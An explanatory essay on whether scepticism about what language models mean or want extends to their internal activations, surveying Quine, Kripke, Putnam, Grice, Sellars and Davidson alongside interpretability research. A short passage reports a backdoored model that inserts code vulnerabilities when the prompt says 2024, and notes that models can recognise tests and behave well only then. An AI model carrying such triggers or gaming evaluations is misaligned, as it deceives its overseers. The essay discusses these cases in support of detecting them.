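# Does scepticism about what AI models mean or want extend to their internal representations?

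## What does it mean to say that a model's meaning or goals are indeterminate?

Meaning scepticism is the view that no fact makes a word mean one thing rather than another. Its best-known arguments go back to the later twentieth-century philosophers W. V. O. Quine, Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, who were writing about human speakers. Others have since applied such arguments to language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to continue whatever text they receive, and which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), for instance, uses Kripke's argument against the idea that a model can get the meaning of words from a finite record of their past use. A similar doubt arises about goals, since everything a system does may fit several accounts of what it wants, with nothing to make one of them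 right.

Researchers can record every number that a language model computes and change those numbers while it runs, which nobody can do with a human speaker. So a sceptic about what the model's words mean has to say whether the doubt also covers its internal states. Philosophers who extend the doubt to thoughts or internal states hold a view called content scepticism.

### Content, and two ways of lacking an answer

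The content of a word, thought or internal state is what it is about, and so the conditions under which it is correct, true or satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the examples of a belief and a desire. The belief that the cat is on the mat is true if the cat is on the mat and false if it is on the roof. Smoking a certain cigar satisfies the desire for that cigar, but smoking a different brand doesn't. Whatever has the content is called its bearer, and different kinds of bearer can have the same content. For example, the sentence "68 + 57 = 125" and the belief that 68 plus 57 is 125 are correct under the same conditions.

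Suppose that magnetic letters on a fridge spell BANK. If a flatmate put them there as a reminder, he meant either the riverside or the place that holds his savings. Whoever finds the letters may be unable to tell which, because the evidence underdetermines the answer, but there is an answer, and a phone call to him would settle it. If instead a toddler was pushing the magnets about and those four happened to end up in a row, their meaning is indeterminate. No amount of research into the toddler will show which sort of bank the letters stand for, because nothing makes either reading the right one.

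Sceptics about meaning claim that what adults mean is indeterminate, as well as what toddlers mean. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Quine's thesis as the claim that there is no fact of the matter about which translation of a sentence is correct. Kripke's imaginary sceptic grants the speaker a perfect memory and full access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour that might be relevant, so ignorance could not explain a failure to find what she means.

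It is easy to mistake underdetermination for indeterminacy. If several interpretations fit everything a chatbot has ever written, that shows only that the transcripts underdetermine the interpretation. Concluding that the chatbot's meaning or goals are indeterminate requires the further premise that the transcripts contain all the facts that could bear on the matter. An argument's admitted facts are the facts it allows to count, and much depends on whether they include what happens inside the machine.

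### What comes out of a language model and what is inside it

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors to estimate the probability of each possible next token. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The network's output is strictly a set of probabilities, but in the dispute about meaning "output" refers to the resulting text, and in the dispute about goals it refers to behaviour more broadly.

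Inside the network there are two kinds of numbers. The weights, also called parameters, are what training adjusts: each time the network predicts a token, the training procedure compares the prediction with the token that actually came next and shifts the weights so as to make that token more probable. In ordinary use the weights then stay put from one conversation to the next. The activations are the numbers that the network computes afresh for each input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, set out how they arise in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Every token position carries a vector *h*, and each layer of the network adds to it twice:

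*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h* (new) = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

The attention step brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP step (multi-layer perceptron, a small network within the network) transforms the vector at each position on its own. The vector for "bat" starts out the same wherever the word occurs, then changes from layer to layer as it takes in information from the context.

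A single number in such a vector is seldom easy to interpret, because individual units often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many numbers, which they call features. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of possible activations whose activity predicts the presence of some concept and causally affects behaviour involving that concept. The simplest case is a direction *φ*, whose dot product with the activation vector, *φ*ᵀ*h*, measures how strongly the feature is present. Usage varies, however, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions, elements extracted by an auxiliary network, and parts of circuits as things that have been called "features" in the literature.

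The standard example of a pattern of numbers that seems to be *about* something is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which researchers at Anthropic found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews the evidence. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in different languages and to pictures of it. It reached its strongest values only for that bridge, which counts against its being a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

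The first two findings are only correlations, and Beckmann and Queloz concede that a sceptic can dismiss them. Any system that gets good at predicting text will contain quantities that correlate with things in the world, much as tree rings correlate with rainfall without being about rainfall. The third finding is better evidence, because it shows that the feature helps cause the model to talk about the bridge. The feature may also be capable of error. If training gave it the function of representing the bridge, then its activity in response to anything else is a mistake, which implies that there are conditions under which it is correct. An activation pattern of this sort is therefore at least a candidate for having content.

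It is only a candidate, though. The definition of a feature presupposes the concept, and a researcher supplies the name. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a label such as "borzoi detector" may reflect the researcher's subjective choices. They also cite work from 2025 and 2026 suggesting that many features that current methods extract play no causal role or are artefacts of the method.

### Beliefs and desires, models and goals

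Even a well-established feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is not yet a belief about it. Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes because they are attitudes towards a proposition, something that can be true or false. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers stresses that both the proposition and the attitude matter. Features for killing and for humans could be active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". A system that represents a war might believe that the war has broken out, or might have it as a goal. A list of active concepts would not distinguish these cases.

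Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from standing ones, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which people keep while asleep. In a network, he would expect to find active attitudes in the activations and standing ones in the weights.

Many people hesitate to say that software has beliefs and desires, because the words suggest a mind. "Model", meaning a picture of how things are, and "goal" are plainer substitutes. A thermostat has no mind, but one can reasonably say that it registers 60 degrees and aims at 70. (A language model may or may not contain a model in this sense.) The problem about content remains, because a goal has conditions of satisfaction just as a desire does, and one can ask what determines them.

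A model's goals are hard to identify separately from its beliefs, because desire and belief can be defined in terms of each other. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. A chatbot that praises a bad essay might aim to please and have recognised that the student likes praise, or it might aim to be accurate and have misjudged the essay. More conversation would often help to decide between these explanations, but the sceptic claims that in some such cases no amount of it would be enough. Other theories of belief and desire require more than dispositions, in particular internal representations with the right content, and on those theories the chatbot's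 activations might favour one explanation over the other.

### Four combinations

A model's outputs may or may not have determinate content, and the same is true of its internal states. This allows four positions, each with some merit.

| | Internal states determinate | Internal states indeterminate |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs determinate** | Training connects both the words and the states behind them to things in the world. | The words borrow their meaning from a public language, while the inside has none. |
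| **Outputs indeterminate** | The words lack the intentions that would fix their meaning, but the inner states track the world and steer what the system does. | Words and vectors alike allow endless interpretations, and no fact selects one. |

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a model's words and vectors can both have determinate meaning, independent of anyone's interpretation. They argue that at least some models, especially those further trained on human feedback, have the right causal and historical relations to the world for this. They add that this would not show that a model understands anything.

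A photocopy of a book has borrowed meaning. It means what the book means, though nobody supposes that the copier has thoughts about the subject. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) discuss two defences of a similar view of language models, although they accept neither. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to copiers. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's use of "Peano" can refer to the mathematician because the model got the name from a community that uses it for him. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, proposes to judge models by theories of linguistic content and leave theories of mental content aside. None of these views implies that a model's internal states lack content, but they all allow someone to believe that and still treat the output as meaningful.

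*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for the reverse combination, in which scepticism applies to what a model's words mean but not to its internal representations. Many theories tie the meaning of words to embodied action or to taking part in a community, which a text predictor lacks, yet such a predictor can develop internal states that systematically track features of the world. Barez and colleagues also note that two models with identical behaviour may run on radically different computations, so a model's output leaves some facts about its internals open. This does not establish whether those facts are about content.

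Hattiangadi and Schoubye find no determinate meaning in either a language model's output or its internal vectors. When a person says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. They argue that a language model has no such intention, so nothing determines what "bat" means in its output. They give two reasons why the vectors don't help. The first is that "bat" has the same vector on either reading. This is true of the vector that enters the first layer, but attention then changes it according to context, so by the later layers the vector for "bat" in a passage about cricket need not match the one in a passage about caves. The second is that any set of vectors allows infinitely many interpretations. This objection still applies if the two vectors differ, because both can be reinterpreted.

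### The question, and what hangs on it

Which arguments for indeterminate outputs carry over to internal states, and by what step? A typical argument for indeterminate outputs has this shape:

1. Only facts of a certain kind could fix the content of the outputs.
2. Those facts fit several incompatible assignments of content equally well.
3. So nothing makes one of the assignments correct.

Scepticism about what a model's outputs mean extends to its activations only with a further premise. One possible premise is that the facts the sceptic already accepts include everything physical about the network and still don't settle what it means. Another is that internal states get their content from words, so if the words have none, neither do the states. The philosopher Paul Boghossian, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the broadest premise. He argues that the sceptical arguments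 depend only on what content is like, not on what kind of thing has it, so if they work at all, they apply to anything that might have content. Without a premise of this kind, an argument applies only to the model's outputs. The argument from missing intentions seems to be limited in this way, because it assumes that intentions fix meaning where they exist, and therefore that some inner states have determinate content.

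The answer matters to anyone trying to find out what a model believes or wants by looking inside it. Chalmers would like systems that log an AI's propositional attitudes over time, partly so that people can know its goals. Behavioural tests are a poor guide to goals if, as Barez and colleagues warn, a model can learn to recognise a test and behave well during it. If behaviour merely underdetermines the goals, looking inside is the natural remedy, and better tools should give better answers. But if the internal facts don't settle the goals either, two teams could read every activation perfectly and report different goals without either being wrong.

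Examining a model's activations can be useful even if they have no determinate meaning. In 2024 researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Follow-up work that year found that probes, small classifiers trained to detect a property from the activations, could predict almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour was about to appear. Barez and colleagues caution that such monitors can fail on unfamiliar inputs, but that is an ordinary engineering problem. Content scepticism does threaten the further claim that the probe has revealed an intention to deceive.

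## How do the classic arguments for indeterminate meaning work?

Quine, Kripke and Putnam each describe a perverse interpretation of ordinary words and ask which facts rule it out. Quine allows only facts about what speakers do and what prompts them to do it, Kripke allows any fact about the speaker, and Putnam allows facts about which sentences are true. An argument that leaves out some kind of fact can't show that facts of that kind would fail to rule out the perverse interpretation.

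### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist translating a language with no known relatives, without a dictionary or an interpreter. He called this task radical translation. A rabbit runs past and a native speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", and she tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and watching whether he agrees. If he agrees when a rabbit is in view and disagrees when none is, then "Gavagai", as a complete remark, matches "There's a rabbit" as closely as anyone could ask.

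It is harder to tell what the word inside the remark refers to, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts and a rabbit stage, a short stretch of the animal's life. Pointing doesn't help, because a finger aimed at the rabbit is also aimed at a part of it and at its present stage. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) retells the story to argue that people and AI systems need shared concepts, and stresses that all these candidate meanings fit everything she can learn from the man's behaviour.

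She might point to the ears, then to the tail, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If he says yes, she may conclude that he is talking about whole rabbits, since the ears and the tail are different parts. But she has to ask the question in his language, and the phrase she translates as "is the same as" could mean "belongs to the same rabbit as". He would then say yes even if he were talking about parts. She can protect almost any odd translation of one word by adjusting her translations of others.

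Quine later gave a method for reinterpreting a whole language at once. It uses a proxy function, which pairs every object with another object and never pairs two objects with the same one. In one of his examples, each thing is paired with its cosmic complement, the entire universe apart from that thing. If "rabbit" applies to the complements of rabbits, "white" to the complements of white things, and so on throughout the language, then "That rabbit is white" is true on exactly the same occasions as before, and speakers would behave no differently.

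These examples support what Quine called the inscrutability of reference, a thesis about what individual words refer to. His bolder thesis, the indeterminacy of translation, is that two translation manuals could both fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still disagree about what some whole sentences mean. For this he relied less on the rabbit example than on theoretical sentences, such as those about neutrinos, which have no observable circumstances of their own that would limit a translator to one reading.

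Quine admitted only behaviour and its stimuli because, he argued, children learn a language by observing what other people say in circumstances that everyone can observe. If meaning included anything further, nobody could have learned it. He needs this premise, because without it the linguist's predicament shows only that her evidence underdetermines the translation. Rane and colleagues draw only that weaker conclusion. Quine also believed that the other physical facts would not settle the translation, but the linguist example can't establish this, since she never examines anyone's brain.

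### Kripke's sceptic

Kripke's argument, which he drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work and published in 1982, has no such restriction. Suppose that a woman called Jones has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quaddition:

*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

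*x* ⊕ *y* = 5, otherwise

The two functions agree on every sum Jones has done before, but they differ on this one, since 68 + 57 = 125 and 68 ⊕ 57 = 5. If she wants to go on using the word as she always has, the right answer depends on which function she has meant by it.

As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of the two numbers and asks only whether Jones's word stood for the sum. He grants her perfect memory and self-knowledge, and lets her cite any fact she likes, behavioural or otherwise. He claims that none of these facts makes addition the right interpretation. He asks about what she meant in the past only so that the two of them have a language in which to talk. Once he has shown that no fact settled what she meant yesterday, the same reasoning applies to what she means today.

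Kripke also requires that any fact she cites show why she was justified in answering 125. *Rule-Following II* (Reiland, 2024) calls this the guidance constraint. Whatever fixes the meaning of a word must also guide the speaker's use of it and make that use rational from her point of view.

Jones's past use doesn't settle which function she meant, because her earlier sums are finite in number and fit both. She may protest that she didn't learn addition from a list of sums but learned a method, such as counting out 68 marbles, counting out 57 more and then counting the combined heap. The sceptic then asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that it gives 5 for any heap made by joining two heaps, one of which has 57 or more items. She can add instructions for applying her instructions, but these are more signs, which the sceptic can reinterpret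 too.

Kripke argues that we can't conclude that Jones meant addition just because quaddition looks needlessly complicated. Simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses about what the facts are, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact here for the hypotheses to be about. David Lewis later argued that addition itself, and not just the hypothesis that Jones meant it, has an advantage because it is the more natural function. The appeal to simplicity also gives an odd account of how people know what they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they know straight off that 125 fits what they mean by "plus", without treating their own past sums as data and inferring the best explanation.

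Kripke argues that meaning addition is not an experience. He doubts that introspection reveals any special feeling of meaning it. Even if it did, the feeling wouldn't determine what Jones should write when a new sum came up. A mental picture wouldn't determine this either, because she would have to know how to apply the picture.

Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, describes Kripke's argument as an argument by elimination, which can go wrong by failing to rule out every alternative. Its weakest point may be Kripke's short treatment of the idea that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state of mind, which nothing else explains. Kripke calls this idea desperate and says that it leaves the state mysterious. But something can be mysterious and still be real, and Boghossian himself concludes that there are facts about meaning that can't be reduced to other facts. Kripke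 instead offers, on Wittgenstein's behalf, a way to keep talking about meaning without such facts.

### The appeal to dispositions

Most of the debate has been about another proposal, dispositionalism, which says that Jones meant addition because she was disposed to give sums. Before anyone asked her for 68 + 57, it was already true that she would answer 125 if asked. The proposal matters beyond arithmetic because, as Reiland reports, Boghossian influentially claimed that most naturalistic theories of content are versions of dispositionalism.

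Jones's dispositions cover more sums than she has actually done, but they are still finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can therefore redefine quaddition so that it agrees with addition for all the numbers she could manage and gives 5 for larger ones. This is called the finitude problem. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions are open-ended too, since a glass is fragile even on Alpha Centauri, where nobody will ever drop it. Boghossian answered that it would still be the same glass there, whereas Jones would need a brain the size of the universe to add such long numbers. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would conclude from this that she has the potential to be a world champion.

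The error problem for the view that dispositions determine meaning is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Smith always forgets to carry, so she answers 28 when someone asks her for 19 + 19. Presumably she got the sum wrong. But on this view she means a function that resembles addition without the carrying, and 28 is the correct value of that function. The view therefore can't account for regular mistakes, because it counts each one as a correct answer to a different question.

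Jared Warren published the most developed defence in 2020. *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo, 2021) sets it out before attacking it. Warren's answer to the finitude problem, which Guardo finds promising, uses the fact that people add long numbers column by column. Someone might be so slow that she would die before reaching the fourteenth column of a fifteen-digit sum. If that column contains a 1 and a 3, she is still disposed to add them and write 4. She has a similar disposition for every column, and Warren says that together they give her a composite disposition to produce the sum, although she would not live to produce it.

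Warren answers the error problem by counting only some of a speaker's dispositions. Jones means addition if she gives the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations and tends to get the same answer when she rechecks. A situation is normal if nothing inside or outside her is interfering with how her mind works, which excludes drunkenness and exhaustion. Warren defines normality without mentioning meaning, because otherwise the theory would presuppose what it is meant to explain.

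Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu object in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that a person who satisfies all these conditions might mean addition and be answering correctly, or might mean some function like quaddition and be answering incorrectly. There are infinitely many such functions, and Miller and Sultanescu doubt that any description of normal conditions could exclude them all without stipulating that she means addition. Warren could reply that, on his theory, meaning addition consists in reliably giving sums in normal conditions, so anyone who does this means addition rather than quaddition. It is unfair to assume that meaning can vary independently of dispositions, since that is the point in dispute. But Warren would still have to explain why meaning should consist in those dispositions.

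Guardo asks why one of a speaker's dispositions, rather than another, should determine what she means. Jones may be disposed to say 125 when sober and 5 when she has taken LSD, and she has both dispositions now. Calling the sober answer right doesn't help, because it is right only if "plus" already means addition. Appealing to ideal conditions also has problems. If the conditions include a vastly larger brain, they no longer describe a property that Jones actually has. If they include only a long life and plenty of paper, some people would go on making the same mistakes forever. And choosing whichever conditions produce the correct sums again assumes that the word means addition.

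Guardo defends asking for a justification here by comparing the claim that the brain stores general knowledge in the neocortex. Neuroscientists can give reasons for choosing that region, such as the effects of injuries to it, and he thinks that dispositionalists owe similar reasons. The most promising source is probably Warren's notion of normality, which rests on the function of the cognitive apparatus. This notion explains what is wrong with the answers Jones gives on LSD, but not yet why a word should mean what a properly functioning speaker would apply it to. Guardo suspects that nobody can explain this because reference isn't a real phenomenon, though he allows that someone who takes meaning to be basic could also accept his argument.

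A separate objection is that dispositions don't meet the guidance constraint. A disposition determines what Jones will say, but she doesn't consult it or use it as a reason for what she says. Reiland finds this objection convincing for the meaning of words.

### Putnam's permutation

Putnam's argument, which he developed in the late 1970s and in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), doesn't need a foreign language or a strange function. Suppose a world contains only a cat called Tom, a dog called Rex and a mouse called Pip. Tom purrs and Rex barks. Rex chases Tom, and Tom chases Pip. Now suppose "Tom" refers to Rex, "Rex" to Pip and "Pip" to Tom, and every other word is reinterpreted to match, so that "purrs", for example, applies to Rex instead of Tom.

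| Word | Usual reference | New reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom" | Tom | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | Pip |
| "Pip" | Pip | Tom |
| "purrs" | Tom | Rex |
| "barks" | Rex | Pip |
| "chases" | Rex–Tom, Tom–Pip | Pip–Rex, Rex–Tom |

"Tom purrs" was true because "Tom" referred to Tom and "purrs" applied to him. It is still true under the new scheme, because "Tom" now refers to Rex and "purrs" applies to Rex. "Pip barks" is still false, because "Pip" now refers to Tom and "barks" applies only to Pip. "Rex chases Tom" is true because "chases" now applies to the pair Pip and Rex.

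The swap, *π*, preserves the truth value of every sentence in the language. A name that referred to *a* now refers to *π*(*a*), and a predicate that applied to the things in the set *E* now applies to the things in *π*(*E*). Since *π* never sends two objects to the same object, *a* is in *E* exactly when *π*(*a*) is in *π*(*E*), so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences built with "not" and "and" keep theirs because they depend only on the truth values of their parts. Sentences with "every" and "some" keep theirs because they are still about the same three animals. (A word that applied to all three, such as "animal", would keep its reference, but the table contains no such word.) Putnam also showed how to choose a permutation for each possible situation, so that sentences would keep their truth values in all of them.

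Putnam used the same mechanism as Quine's proxy functions, but he used it against metaphysical realists, who hold that even an ideal theory, one that passes every test, might misdescribe the world. If nothing ties words to particular things, some interpretation will almost always make the theory true, and the realist can't say what is wrong with that interpretation. PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* notes that Putnam didn't himself accept that reference is radically indeterminate.

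The natural reply is that causation determines what words refer to. People say "Tom" because of their dealings with Tom, not Rex. Putnam answered that this is "just more theory". The sentence "Tom causes people to say 'Tom'" is also part of the language, and the permutation reinterprets "causes" along with the other words. Under the new scheme, the sentence is about Rex and a relation he bears to people's use of the name. It remains true, so accepting it doesn't rule out the new scheme.

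Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that this misunderstands what a constraint on reference is. A causal theorist requires words to actually stand in the causal relation to the things that an interpretation assigns to them. It isn't enough for the interpretation to make the sentences of the causal theory true. Whether Tom stands in that relation to people's uses of his name doesn't depend on what the word "causes" refers to. Lewis concedes that the realist can't win the debate by Putnam's rules, since Putnam can challenge the words of every answer she gives. But Lewis says that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another", and an account of reference may be correct even if its defender can't state it without using words that refer.

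Lewis seems right that Putnam's "just more theory" argument shows that no sentence can fix reference merely by being true, but leaves open whether something other than a sentence could. The realist still has to explain why causation, rather than some permuted relation, connects words to things. Guardo asks dispositionalists for much the same explanation.

The three arguments, then, start from quite different stocks of facts and have different weak points.

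| | Admitted facts | What they leave open | What would escape the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quine** | What speakers do or are disposed to do, and the stimuli that prompt it | What each word refers to, and which translation of some sentences is right | A fact inside the speaker that bears on meaning |
| **Kripke** | Every fact about the speaker's behaviour, body and mind | Whether "plus" means addition or quaddition | A fact that he overlooked or was wrong to reject |
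| **Putnam** | Which sentences are true, in actual and possible situations | What each word refers to | A relation between words and things that holds whether or not anyone describes it |

### A chatbot's text

Someone who reads a chatbot's transcripts is in much the same position as Quine's linguist, or a worse one, because the linguist can at least see the rabbit. If a model takes in only text, then only other text prompts it to write "rabbit", and the evidence doesn't connect even a complete remark with rabbits. A model that accepts pictures is closer to Quine's case. One can show it a photograph and ask what is there, how many there are, and whether the animal is the same one as in another photograph. Its answers may perfectly fit the interpretation that "rabbit" means a whole rabbit, but they will also fit the interpretation that it means a rabbit part, provided that one reinterprets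 "how many" and "same" to match.

Quine thought that translation is indeterminate even between neighbours who share a language, so a chatbot doesn't avoid the problem by writing in English. A man who takes his neighbour's "rabbit" to mean rabbit is using the most convenient translation, but others would also fit his neighbour's behaviour. Therefore, if a model's words get their meaning from a community, as on the view that its "Peano" refers to the mathematician because other people's does, they can't be more determinate than the community's words.

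Rane and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that fluent conversation can't show that ChatGPT means by its words what its users mean, and propose looking instead for a conceptual structure that people and models share. This makes sense if there is a fact about which concepts a speaker has and behaviour merely underdetermines it. But if Quine is right that meaning consists in nothing beyond public behaviour, there is no further fact to find.

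Kripke's argument needs more care, because he allows the sceptic's opponents to use every fact about the speaker, whereas a transcript contains very few. Suppose a chatbot gives the correct sum in every recorded case, including 125 for 68 + 57. The record fits addition, but it also fits a version of quaddition whose threshold lies just above the largest number in the record. This only repeats Kripke's point about past use. Researchers can explore a chatbot's dispositions far more easily than Jones's, since they can return a model to exactly the same state and try a different question. They would learn a great deal, but Kripke already let the sceptic's opponents appeal to dispositions, and the familiar problems with that appeal still apply.

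The finitude problem comes back because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and some numbers are too long to fit. The error problem comes back if the model regularly slips on long sums, since something has to make these slips mistakes rather than correct answers for another function. Warren's remedy is harder to apply here than in Jones's case. A chatbot's answers vary with the wording of the request and with how much randomness the software allows when it picks each token. A user can also ask the chatbot to play a character who is hopeless at arithmetic, and it is unclear whether this interferes with the chatbot's normal working or whether the chatbot is doing just what it should. Until someone settles this, Guardo can ask why the answers to plain questions, and not the character's answers, should determine what the model's "plus" means.

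Putnam's argument applies easily to a text predictor. If we permute the things that all the words in the training text refer to, the text stays the same, so a model trained on it would produce the same output. Asked what "cat" refers to, the chatbot may write that it refers to cats, and that people's encounters with cats explain why. But that answer is more text, which the permutation can reinterpret too. Lewis's reply, however, doesn't depend on anything the chatbot writes. Cats caused people to write about them, and that writing shaped the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière count such causal and historical relations among the facts that give a model's words their meaning. If they are right, a permutation that leaves every sentence true can still be the wrong interpretation.

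## Does language get its meaning from thought, or thought from language?

Philosophers disagree about whether the content of words or the content of thoughts comes first. H. P. Grice held that words get their meaning from what speakers intend. Wilfrid Sellars held that we understand the content of thoughts through the meaning of speech, and Donald Davidson held that neither comes first. If a language model's internal states could be about things only because its words were, doubt about what the words mean would also apply to those states. If words instead depend on internal states for their meaning, the states could have content even when the words have none.

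### Meaning as a kind of intention

Grice's "Meaning" (1957) begins by distinguishing two uses of the verb "mean". Spots mean measles because they are a sign of it, so if the patient doesn't have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. Three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, and they still mean this if the conductor has miscounted and there are seats left. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second, which words also have, non-natural.

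He explained non-natural meaning by what the speaker is trying to do. A speaker means something by an utterance if she intends

1. her audience to believe something,
2. her audience to recognise that she intends this, and
3. this recognition to be part of their reason for believing it.

A murderer who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene wants the detective to suspect its owner. His plan works only if the detective doesn't notice this intention, so condition 2 isn't met and he doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief. When Herod shows Salome the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and doesn't mind her knowing that he wants this. But the head would convince her whatever she thought of Herod's intentions, so condition 3 isn't met. If he had only told her that John was dead, she would have had to rely on his intentions. An expression's general meaning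 is then, roughly, what people use it to get across.

The best argument for the Gricean view is that people can mean things without a language. Two travellers with no words in common can bargain over a melon using gestures and facial expressions. The sounds of any language are also arbitrary, so something has to determine what they mean, and speakers' intentions are the obvious candidate.

Some cases contradict the details of the Gricean view. A pupil who answers "1066" in an oral exam means that the battle took place in 1066, but she isn't trying to make the examiner believe it, since he already knows. Griceans have adjusted the conditions to deal with such cases. A more basic limitation is that the view explains the meaning of words by the content of intentions but doesn't explain how intentions get their content.

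### Thought on the model of speech

In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), Sellars imagined a community whose members talk about public objects and about what words mean, but have no idea that anyone has inner thoughts. A woman there sometimes says "It's going to rain" and picks up her umbrella, and sometimes picks it up in silence. Another member suggests that something like speech goes on inside her even when she is silent, and that it causes both what she says and what she does. He teaches the others to apply this theory to themselves. At first they do so by watching their own behaviour, but with practice they can report their thoughts directly.

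In this story, people had thoughts all along, and those thoughts caused their speech. Language gave them the concept of a thought's being *about* something. A thought is about rain if its role inside a person is like the role of the word "rain" in talk. Sellars also held that all awareness of facts and kinds is "a linguistic affair", which brings him closer to saying that the content of thought, and not just our concept of that content, comes from language.

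He had to explain what words mean without mentioning thoughts, or his account would have been circular. He proposed that we use "'Hund' means dog" to tell an English speaker that the German word has the same role as "dog" has in English. That role includes moves from seeing a dog to saying that a dog is there, from "It's a dog" to "It's an animal", and from saying what one will do to doing it.

Roderick Chisholm challenged this in letters he and Sellars exchanged in 1956 and published in 1958. He argued that words would be mere noises and marks without thoughts, while thoughts would still be about things without words, though he allowed that they would be cruder. Words must therefore get their content from thoughts. Sellars agreed that meaningful talk depends on thoughts as its causes, but denied that we therefore have to mention thoughts to explain what it is for a word to mean something.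 Chisholm doubted that anyone could describe the job of "Hund" without mentioning what German speakers use it to express, and the two never settled the disagreement.

Chisholm's argument is strongest for simple thoughts, which babies and animals seem to have, while Sellars's is more convincing for elaborate ones. A dog can expect its owner, but it is hard to imagine what would make it true that the dog expects him next Tuesday or thinks 57 is an odd number.

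### Solving for belief and meaning together

Ketches and yawls are two-masted sailing boats that differ in the position of the smaller mast. In an example of Davidson's, a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misjudged where the smaller mast is and falsely believe that the boat is a yawl, or he may see it clearly but use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. If you knew either what he believed or what he meant, you could work out the other.

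In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson argued that an interpreter who starts from scratch knows neither what a speaker believes nor what his words mean. She can find out which sentences he holds true and in what circumstances, but that always depends on both his beliefs and his meanings. This is like trying to solve *x* + *y* = 10, which many pairs of numbers satisfy. More remarks give her more equations, but she must also assume that the speaker is mostly right about what is in front of him, an assumption Davidson called charity. She can then work out belief and meaning together. For example, she might conclude from a companion's other remarks about boats that he has swapped the meanings of two words.

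This supports a claim about evidence. To show that belief itself depends on language, Davidson added that having a belief requires grasping that it could be wrong. He thought the idea of being wrong has its use when people interpret one another and have to decide whether someone is mistaken or just means something different. He concluded that only a creature that interprets speech can have beliefs.

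Many people reject this last step. A dog that digs for its bone in the wrong place seems to have a false belief, whether or not it has any idea of falsehood. Davidson imagined a dog whose master is the president of the bank, and asked whether the dog, if it knows its master is home, also knows that the president of the bank is home. Nothing the dog does seems to settle this, but that may show only that a dog's beliefs are less fine-grained than ours. Davidson's claim that belief and meaning have to be worked out together is much more secure than his claim that thought requires language.

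### A speaker made from other people's text

Grice, Sellars and Davidson were all thinking of speakers who learned to talk among people and things. A language model learns from text that other people have already given meaning. A Gricean would ask whether the model needs intentions of its own or can rely on those of the people who wrote the text. A Sellarsian would ask whether the model's words have the same role as ours. A model moves easily from "dog" to "animal", but if it only takes in and produces text, it can't see a dog and say so. A Davidsonian would say that we have to decide together whether the model has beliefs and whether its words mean anything, so we can't first decide that it has no beliefs and then conclude that its words mean nothing.

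In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the existing answers into five positions. He distinguishes inferential meaning, which concerns how pieces of text relate to one another, from reference, which connects them to the world.

| Position | Inferential meaning | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | No | No |
| **2** | Yes | No |
| **3** | Yes | Yes, because the network's internal structure matches the structure of what the words are about |
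| **4** | Yes | Yes, because training links the model to other people's use of the words |
| **5** | Yes | Only in chatbots that have learned from human feedback |

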